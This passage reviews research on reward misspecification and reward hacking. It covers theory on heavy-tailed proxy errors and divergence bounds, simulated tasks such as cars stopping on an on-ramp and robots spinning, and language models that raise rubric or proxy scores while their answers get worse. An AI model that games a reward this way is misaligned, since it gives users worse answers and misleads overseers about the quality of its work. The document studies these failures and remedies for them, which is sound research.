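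The bound depends on the correlation and on how far the policy moves, not on whether the proxy is linear. It doesn't cover anything that the reference policy never does. A language model gives almost every response some small probability, so the bound technically applies, but χ² can be very large. If the new policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, χ² is about a million, while the more usual Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is only about 14.

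The bound also requires the two policies to reach similar situations, not just to act similarly in each one. A medical controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy every time stays close to it at each step, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for tasks with many steps, almost none of the possible penalties on step-by-step action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of closeness are the same.

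### Errors with heavy tails

Developers normally use the KL penalty, and whether it is enough depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, that policy's true reward stays close to the reference policy's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

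For example, suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. A new policy picks a response with an error above 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward rises by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.011. If it instead picks responses with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 attempts, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.011 could raise the average error by at most about 0.15.

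Optimisation works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, training with penalty weight β raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the error rises four times as fast as the true reward, but the true reward still rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases between these extremes. Optimisation remains useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

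Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. Under Starling 7B, the larger of the two, scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 with a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed, but they don't show that the errors were independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably weren't.

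This result gives the clearest reason of any here to care about the shape of the reward. Rescaling a heavy-tailed score leaves it heavy-tailed, while clipping each score or passing it through an S-shaped curve removes the tail. A feature-linear reward is safe in this respect if its features are bounded. If a feature can occasionally be enormous, as clicks or money earned can, a linear reward passes the extreme values on in full. The developer has to apply the clip or curve to each score before averaging. If the objective transforms only the average, a few extreme responses can still push it close to its ceiling with almost no KL divergence.

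Changing the penalty is another option. In the example with errors above 10,000 or a million, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 either way, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage both policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). If the errors have "sub-Weibull" tails, a fixed limit on such a divergence keeps the proxy reward from growing without bound. These tails can be heavier than exponential, but not as heavy as the 1/x² tail in the example. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward will improve.

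### How much a safe reward has to specify

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy also limits the policy's usefulness, so a developer may prefer to make the reward more accurate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information this would take. They assume an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank a great many of them correctly.

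The theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward. Suppose safety requires an average true reward of 0.5, maximising an unrelated reward would yield close to zero (0.01 in the formula), and even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

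That is a lot of comparisons but only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes. The theorem gives such a figure only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes terabytes of information, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

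The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's. If the true reward is linear in known features, nearly the opposite holds, because a few weights determine the value of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal reward and argue that this kind of generalisation wouldn't help much. But their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. A broad group such as "the power grid stays on" would contain something attainable in nearly every environment, so the factor of a million would shrink to about 1. The theorem is therefore most worrying where nobody knows which features matter.

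They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by a limited amount will beat the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem doesn't give that amount.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation increases or turns exactly once, which would make the search simple. The 10-unit example behaves this way, with its only peak at the even split. When the conditions don't hold, the true reward can turn more than once. Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 0, 1, 0 and 5, and the reference policy gives the last three with probabilities of about 1%, one in a million and one in a trillion. As a developer relaxes the KL penalty,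 the average true reward rises to about 0.8, falls to about 0.35 and then climbs towards 5. Stopping at the first decline would miss most of the gain here, but continuing past the peak in the 10-unit example would lose the gain already made. The proxy reward rises throughout in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

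## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulation, researchers can choose a true reward, hide it from the learner, and measure how much of it the learner earns while maximising a proxy. The theory roughly predicts that slightly wrong weights on the right features will do limited harm, but that leaving out a feature can do a great deal.

### Hand-written rewards and more capable learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine proxy rewards for four environments. The learner drives some of the cars in a traffic simulator, sets the level of social distancing in a model of a COVID-19 epidemic, gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and plays the Atari game Riverraid.

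Errors in the proxy rewards fall into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses the wrong measurement for a concept, such as average velocity instead of commute time for traffic flow. A proxy with a scope error covers only part of the domain. For example, optimizing velocity on highways alone can push congestion onto local streets.

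| Environment | Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
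| COVID | Misweighting | Penalises health costs too little | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Includes a penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and for four of the other five, which fits the theory. But nine proxies is a small sample, and Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight. Misweighting was also less safe than the table suggests. When they trained the Riverraid learner for longer on a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In their benchmark for detecting bad policies, one of the researchers labelled 7 of the 10 policies from a misweighted version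 of the merging task as problematic.

The clearest example of reward hacking is the blocked on-ramp mentioned earlier. Learners with small networks merge onto the highway and slow the other cars slightly, while learners with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp.

Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp and never arrives, the other 19 drive at 30, and the average velocity of all 20 rises to 28.5. Each of the 19 drivers then saves 20 seconds over three kilometres.

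Part of the problem is that average velocity is linear in each car's speed, so stopping one car in 20 lowers the average by at most that car's share of it. Commute time, however, is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as a car slows to a halt. A reward linear in commute time would have penalised the stopped car heavily.

Pan and colleagues made learners more capable in four ways. They made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, trained for longer, let cars choose their acceleration more precisely, and gave the COVID learner more test results. Where larger networks led to reward hacking, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell. More precise acceleration also lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so a developer watching only the proxy would hardly have noticed a change. Extra COVID tests had a similar, smaller effect.

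Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID learner tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues treat the early tightening as a failure because strict rules are politically damaging when few people are visibly ill. In the glucose task, larger learners reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the safer treatment costs more only if it uses over 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevents.

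A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward didn't prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, and it was negative only in the merging task with average velocity as the proxy. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start of training. Pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no hacking, which is roughly consistent with the theorem about correlated proxies.

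### A reward learned from 52,326 comparisons

Developers who can't write a good reward may try to learn one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts at each task. For every pair of attempts at a task, they used the true reward to label which was better, which gave 52,326 preferences per task. They fitted a neural network with two hidden layers to these preferences and trained a new policy on its scores.

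| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for new policy | Learned reward's score for expert policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The policy results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. Test accuracy is the share of unseen pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The last two columns show that each learned reward scored the poor new policy above the expert, which suggests that the training algorithm was not at fault.

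The accuracy figures were misleading because the test pairs came from another 60 attempts, produced the same way as the training data. Optimising the learned reward took the robots into situations that those attempts didn't cover, such as an arm spinning very fast.

In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon forward also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward forward movement. If the mouth is at position 0 and positions in front of it are negative, moving from −10 to −1 brings the spoon both forward and closer. At +10, the spoon is behind the person's head, but the learned reward is higher than at the mouth.

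The true reward's slope reverses at the mouth, but the slope of the reward learned by the network stayed nearly constant. A linear reward with the same signed position as a feature would also get this wrong, because one weight can't reward approaching from both sides. Using distance as the feature would avoid this problem. In the reaching task, the true reward is exactly linear in the distance to the target and the squared size of the action.

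Tien and colleagues also studied how the choice of features affects performance. The network for the reaching task received five numbers that affected the true reward and eight that didn't, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. The robot did worse the more of these distractors they left in, and removing all of them improved its performance drastically. In the recorded attempts, faster rotation was by chance correlated with slightly higher reward, so the robot learned to spin. Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because its main error involved a feature that affected the true reward.

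Leaving out a relevant feature did even more damage. In one comparison, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4% of the time when it received no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy itself didn't need the missing information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

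The itch-scratching robot still failed when Tien and colleagues gave its reward model more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. The network already received the measurements that define a proper scratch, including the force applied and how far the tool had moved since it last touched the arm. Performance improved greatly once they added a feature for whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

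By contrast, the true reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. With 52,326 preferences, the learned reward gave the expert policy a much higher score (816) than the new policy (191). The new policy still performed poorly, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm.

Larger reward networks didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues measured how far the rewards learned by a standard network and a larger one were from the true reward, with 0 meaning equivalent. On the training data, the larger network was closer to the true reward, at 0.210 against 0.233. In situations that came up while policies were training, it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. Noisy labels also produced a reward that was closer on the training data and further away during policy training.

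Tien and colleagues compared networks of several sizes but didn't test a linear reward, the simplest possible kind, so their results don't show whether it would have done better. The feeding task is a reason to doubt that it would have done better with the same inputs.

They also tried two common remedies. A penalty for moving away from the training data made performance worse, apparently because the robot could exploit errors in the penalty too. Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds left performance poor, even though test error was very low.

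### Correcting a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with repeated comparisons. They start from a hand-written proxy and learn a correction to it:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is a neural network, and the first round doesn't use it. Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward and comparing its attempts with those of a reference policy. The round ends by refitting g to all the comparisons collected so far.

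If a rater prefers one attempt but the proxy scores the other higher, g could fix the ranking by raising the preferred attempt's score or lowering the other's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the worse attempt's score, since they expect most harmful errors in hand-written rewards to be overestimates. A second penalty discourages corrections where the proxy already agrees with the rater. Both penalties weaken as the proxy and the rater agree on more comparisons.

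Here is a small example, similar to ones in the paper:

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C (reference policy) | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

The learner first chooses A. The rater prefers C, so the correction lowers A's score below 5. After this single comparison, the learner chooses B, the best plan. But if D were really worth 12, the method could miss it. The rater would prefer B to C, and the proxy would also rank B above C, so nothing would prompt another correction. The paper describes a fallback that explores more widely when necessary, but the main experiments don't use it because it is impractical with complex rewards.

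Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, COVID and glucose tasks like those of Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch and with other ways of using or correcting the proxy. After two rounds, the method did substantially better than every alternative in all tasks but traffic, where it matched a reward learned from scratch. Over the whole experiment, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks.

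The main comparison used only three seeds. A later revision added six more, though for fewer rounds in every task except the tomato one. The method outperformed every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round in every task except traffic. No alternative significantly outperformed it after the first round of comparisons.

Each round still used hundreds or thousands of comparisons: 361 in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the COVID task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all the labels from the true reward, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In the tomato task, performance got worse when they doubled the noise, which would lower a rater's accuracy from 90% to 75%.

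The tomato task also shows why a hand-written starting point can help. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch counted every visit, so the robot stayed beside one tomato. The hand-written proxy's main fault was a bonus for visiting a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered, so correcting it required learning much less.

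The benefit seems to come from the information in the proxy, not from its simplicity or linearity. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network, their method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task. They conclude that learning from scratch would probably be better then. The corrected reward also isn't usually linear, since g is a network with three to five hidden layers.

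One experiment tested a linear correction to a linear proxy in three randomly generated problems with six states each. As the paper's theory predicts, the total loss from choosing worse policies grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. But the experiment didn't compare the linear correction with a neural one, so it doesn't show whether linearity helped.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose settings such as network size partly by using attempts from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do. They did the same for rewards learned from scratch, so the comparison may still be fair. Second, training for much longer on the corrected reward made the policy worse in the glucose task, so a reward repaired for one amount of optimisation isn't necessarily safe for more.

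### Training against the worst plausible reward

A developer can leave the proxy uncorrected and train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with it, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The method assumes a correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under a reference policy.

In the general version, the true reward can be any function with the right correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The worst possible change in true reward is then

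rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

where χ² is again the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Roughly, χ² measures the whole change in behaviour and G² measures the part that the proxy accounts for. The worst true reward penalises the remainder. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, for example, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2 when r is 0.8, but could fall by about 0.37 when r is 0.5.

The feature-linear version considers only true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This rules out true rewards that penalise arbitrary actions in ways the features don't capture. The learner therefore has fewer possible rewards to account for and can depart further from the reference policy. The policy is a neural network in both versions.

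The paper compares the two versions with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, using five seeds. Zero in this table means no better or worse than the reference policy:

| Task and method | Actual true reward | Worst case, features in the proxy | Worst case, features in the true reward | Worst case, any correlated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, chi-squared penalty | 16.91 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −19,600 |
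| Traffic, general | 12.70 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −268 |
| Traffic, feature-linear | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −11,900 |
| COVID, chi-squared penalty | −1.04 | −2.41 | −2.65 | −5,310,000 |
| COVID, general | 1.25 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −63 |
| COVID, feature-linear | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 | −682,000 |

When the true reward uses only the features in the proxy, the feature-linear version has the best worst case in both tasks, and it is the only method whose worst case beats the reference policy. In the next column, the true reward can also use features that were absent during training (commute time in the traffic task and political cost in the COVID task). The feature-linear version's worst case then falls below zero in both tasks. It is also worse than the general version's in the traffic task, but still much better in the COVID task.

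The general version's worst case is the same with or without the new features. In the COVID task, its policy's average score on political cost is exactly zero, so including that feature does not make the worst case any worse. For the feature-linear policy, the worst-case reward puts a weight of 0.97 on political cost.

The last column shows how much the linear assumption matters. If the true reward can be any function with the right correlation, the feature-linear policy could do far worse than the general policy. These figures are extreme because the worst-case reward can heavily penalise anything the reference policy rarely does. A developer would probably consider many such rewards absurd.

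The feature-linear version also earned more true reward than the general one in both tasks, even though the true reward included a feature it wasn't given. In the traffic task, protection against every correlated reward lowered true reward by 3.76 standard deviations. In the tomato task, the general version earned 4.56, less than the 6.28 earned with the chi-squared penalty. Max-min training protects against unlikely rewards as well as likely ones, and protecting against both reduces the true reward the policy earns.

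Some of the improvement over the chi-squared penalty comes from better estimation. All three methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy does something than the reference policy does. The paper reports that the original method undertrained this network. Training it properly raised the chi-squared method's true reward in the COVID task from −1.04 to 1.18, almost as high as the general version's 1.25, but lowered it in the traffic task from 16.91 to 10.26.

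Another difficulty is that a developer who can't observe the true reward can't measure the correlation r. The experiments used whichever of several values gave the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for the traffic task and 0.7 for the COVID task. But assuming a higher r improves the worst-case score of any policy that raises the proxy reward, so a good score may partly reflect an optimistic assumption.

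The feature-linear results come from only these two tasks. The rewards used in the glucose task had just one feature, and the tomato reward is hard to express as a weighted sum of features. The glucose simulator provides many other health measurements, but choosing among them would require medical knowledge. The paper calls the design of meaningful features an unresolved problem, and its linear method can't solve it because the method needs the features at the start.

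### Why these experiments don't isolate linearity

Three of the four studies use traffic, COVID and glucose simulators from the same sources, so the four are not entirely independent. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treat health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, while the two later studies do the reverse. Success in these tasks shows that a method can recover the reward the researchers chose, which may not be the one a patient would choose.

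None of the studies changes only whether the reward is linear. The two versions of max-min training come closest, but both start from the same weighted sum and differ only in the true rewards they guard against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' comparison with learning from scratch changes both the form of the reward and how much the developer tells the learner at the start.

A direct test would fit a linear reward and a neural network to the same comparisons, using the same features, and then train the same kind of learner on each. Researchers could start with features in which the true reward is linear, such as distance to the mouth. They could then replace distance with signed position, or remove it, and see which reward fails first as the learner becomes more capable.

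## Experiments with language models

Researchers who study reward hacking in language models rarely have a true reward to check against, because human judgements are expensive to collect in large numbers. The gold-model design avoids this problem by treating the scores of a large reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. Researchers use the gold model to label pairs of responses, fit a smaller proxy reward model to those labels, optimise against the proxy, and record how the gold score changes.

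The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Nobody retrains the language model, but selection still moves its behaviour away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.8 for n = 16, 4.5 for n = 256 and 10 for n = 60,000.

### Reward model size and data

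Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

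Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the KL divergence at which the score starts to fall. Larger proxies fitted to the same 90,000 comparisons had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

These results count against the idea that a simpler reward is safer, if "simpler" means "smaller". But even a network with 3 million parameters scores responses by features it has learned, which are presumably cruder than those a larger network learns, so the experiment doesn't test features that a person has chosen in advance.

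*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports this reading. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but the same rise and fall occurs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The decline can start, for example, when longer answers are usually better in the training data. The proxy may then reward length without limit, even in answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind caused most of the decline. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true reward would have kept rising.

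Gao and colleagues' other findings differ somewhat from those in simulated environments, where larger learners often exploited a proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The usual KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

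Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined the effect of data in more detail in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy. The gain grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If it were exactly proportional, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

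For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact formula is uncertain. The evidence for slow growth is stronger, since both formulas fitted far better than √M or M. Reaching these peaks also requires seeing the gold score and stopping at the best n, which a developer can't do.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain. In their model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

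σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Within the model, this limit applies to any reward the developer fits, including a linear one. But the model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, as Marklund and colleagues' theorem does for outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a large advantage for a linear reward with the right features.

### Thirteen named features

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues come closest to testing such a reward directly in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They chose 13 features, including factuality, relevance, readability, repetitiveness and whether a response was too long, and had a language model score each response on each feature. They then fit the weights by logistic regression on the differences between two responses' scores, adding response length as a feature where it helped. The reward was the weighted sum of the features, with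 at most 14 weights to learn.

For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, as an ordinary reward model on the same data. One version of their method also used Flan-T5-XL to score the features, and another used the more powerful GPT-3.5. The data consisted of 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant (HH-RLHF) and one of answers to questions posted online (SHP).

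They first tested how much each type of reward depended on the particular comparisons used to fit it. They split the data in half, fitted one reward to each half, selected responses with the first reward and scored them with the second. The two feature-based rewards, which have fourteen weights each and so can fit less of the noise in the data, agreed much more closely than the two fine-tuned ones, even at n = 256.

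In a gold-model test, the gap between proxy and gold scores was also smaller for the feature-based rewards, and it opened up later. This test went up to n = 256 with Flan-T5 and only up to 16 with GPT-3.5. A smaller gap means that the proxy predicted the gold score more accurately, which doesn't necessarily mean that the selected responses were better. For that, Go and colleagues asked another language model, Claude 2, to compare the best of 16 responses with one picked at random:

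| Reward used for selection | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On the first dataset, the advantage of 0.74 over 0.59 is convincing because the standard errors are about 0.03. On the second, 0.58 and 0.56 are effectively the same, given standard errors of about 0.04. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial.

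The feature-based reward is linear only in its last step. A large neural network assesses one of the features, helpfulness, which is close to what the raters were judging. The feature prompts also specify what that network should look for, whereas the fine-tuned model had to learn this from the comparisons. The linear reward therefore started with more information, much like the corrected hand-written rewards in the simulated environments. A neural network fitted to the same 13 scores would have been a fairer baseline.

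The optimisation was also mild. Selecting from 256 responses can pick out one with mistaken feature scores only if the language model happens to produce it, while reinforcement learning can train a model to produce such responses more often.

### Rubrics as weighted sums

Developers now train language models directly on rewards of this form, known as rubric rewards. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A language model acting as grader decides whether a response meets each criterion. If sᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and all the weights wᵢ are positive, the usual reward is

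R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This is a feature-linear reward whose features are the grader's verdicts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports gains from training on rubric rewards. The average score over seven benchmarks in writing, dialogue, medicine and science rose from 39.2 to 45.6 for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and from 44.0 to 50.4 for a model with 8 billion. However, training the smaller model only to imitate a set of good responses raised its average to 45.0, so the rubric reward may account for little of the improvement.

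Training can also raise a rubric score without improving the responses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the grader's verdicts with three more capable models. At regular points in training, they measured how often all three checkers disagreed with the grader about criteria it had just begun to count as met. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

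The wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim.

These proportions hardly changed during training or between graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many such errors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the wider problem as satisfying a criterion's wording but not its meaning, and traces it to the ambiguity of ordinary language.

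A better grader can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. In medicine, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 0.85 lower on factual correctness.

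The weights probably explain this, since about 90% of the total weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 9% concerned mistakes or content to avoid. Facts an answer should mention are easier to list than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. This explanation fits the theory that optimisation sacrifices whatever a reward omits. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the weights to test it, and they ran each training setup only once.

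### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to the sum itself. After rubric training on medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

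Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers edited the original model's answers and rescored them with the rubric reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the criteria were combined. One version sorted the criteria into groups, and a group earned its combined weight only if the response met every criterion in it. Suppose there are four criteria of equal weight. The first three, which are to send the user to hospital, explain why, and say what to do on the way, form one group. The fourth, to mention fluids, is on its own.

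| Response | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital, reason, what to do on the way | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | Reason, what to do on the way, fluids | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The sum treats the two responses as equally good, although B never sends the user to hospital.

Here are the main results of the medical experiment, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | Doctors' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
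|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovers about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria and also improves the score on the detailed rubrics. Changing the weights or shortening the answers recovers almost nothing. The comparison keeps the criteria and the training algorithm the same, so it is stronger evidence about linearity than any result from the simulated environments. It suggests that a reward that is linear in its criteria can do more harm than a nonlinear one.

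The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the grader gives one verdict for a whole group of criteria instead of judging each criterion alone. The overall score works at least as well as the groups, so the benefit may come from judging criteria together rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. Every version still scores well below the original model on the doctors' criteria, so the sum can't be the whole problem. Omissions from the rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, may account for much of the rest.

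The harm also varies by subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered scores on measures of appropriateness for each subject by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little. Rewriting each group as a single description and adding a condition that cancels the group's credit worked better. In the medical version, one such condition is delaying urgent care.

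A stricter rule can also make learning harder. When the researchers put all of the rewritten medical criteria into a single group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches sampled during training, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps a model that can't yet meet every criterion.

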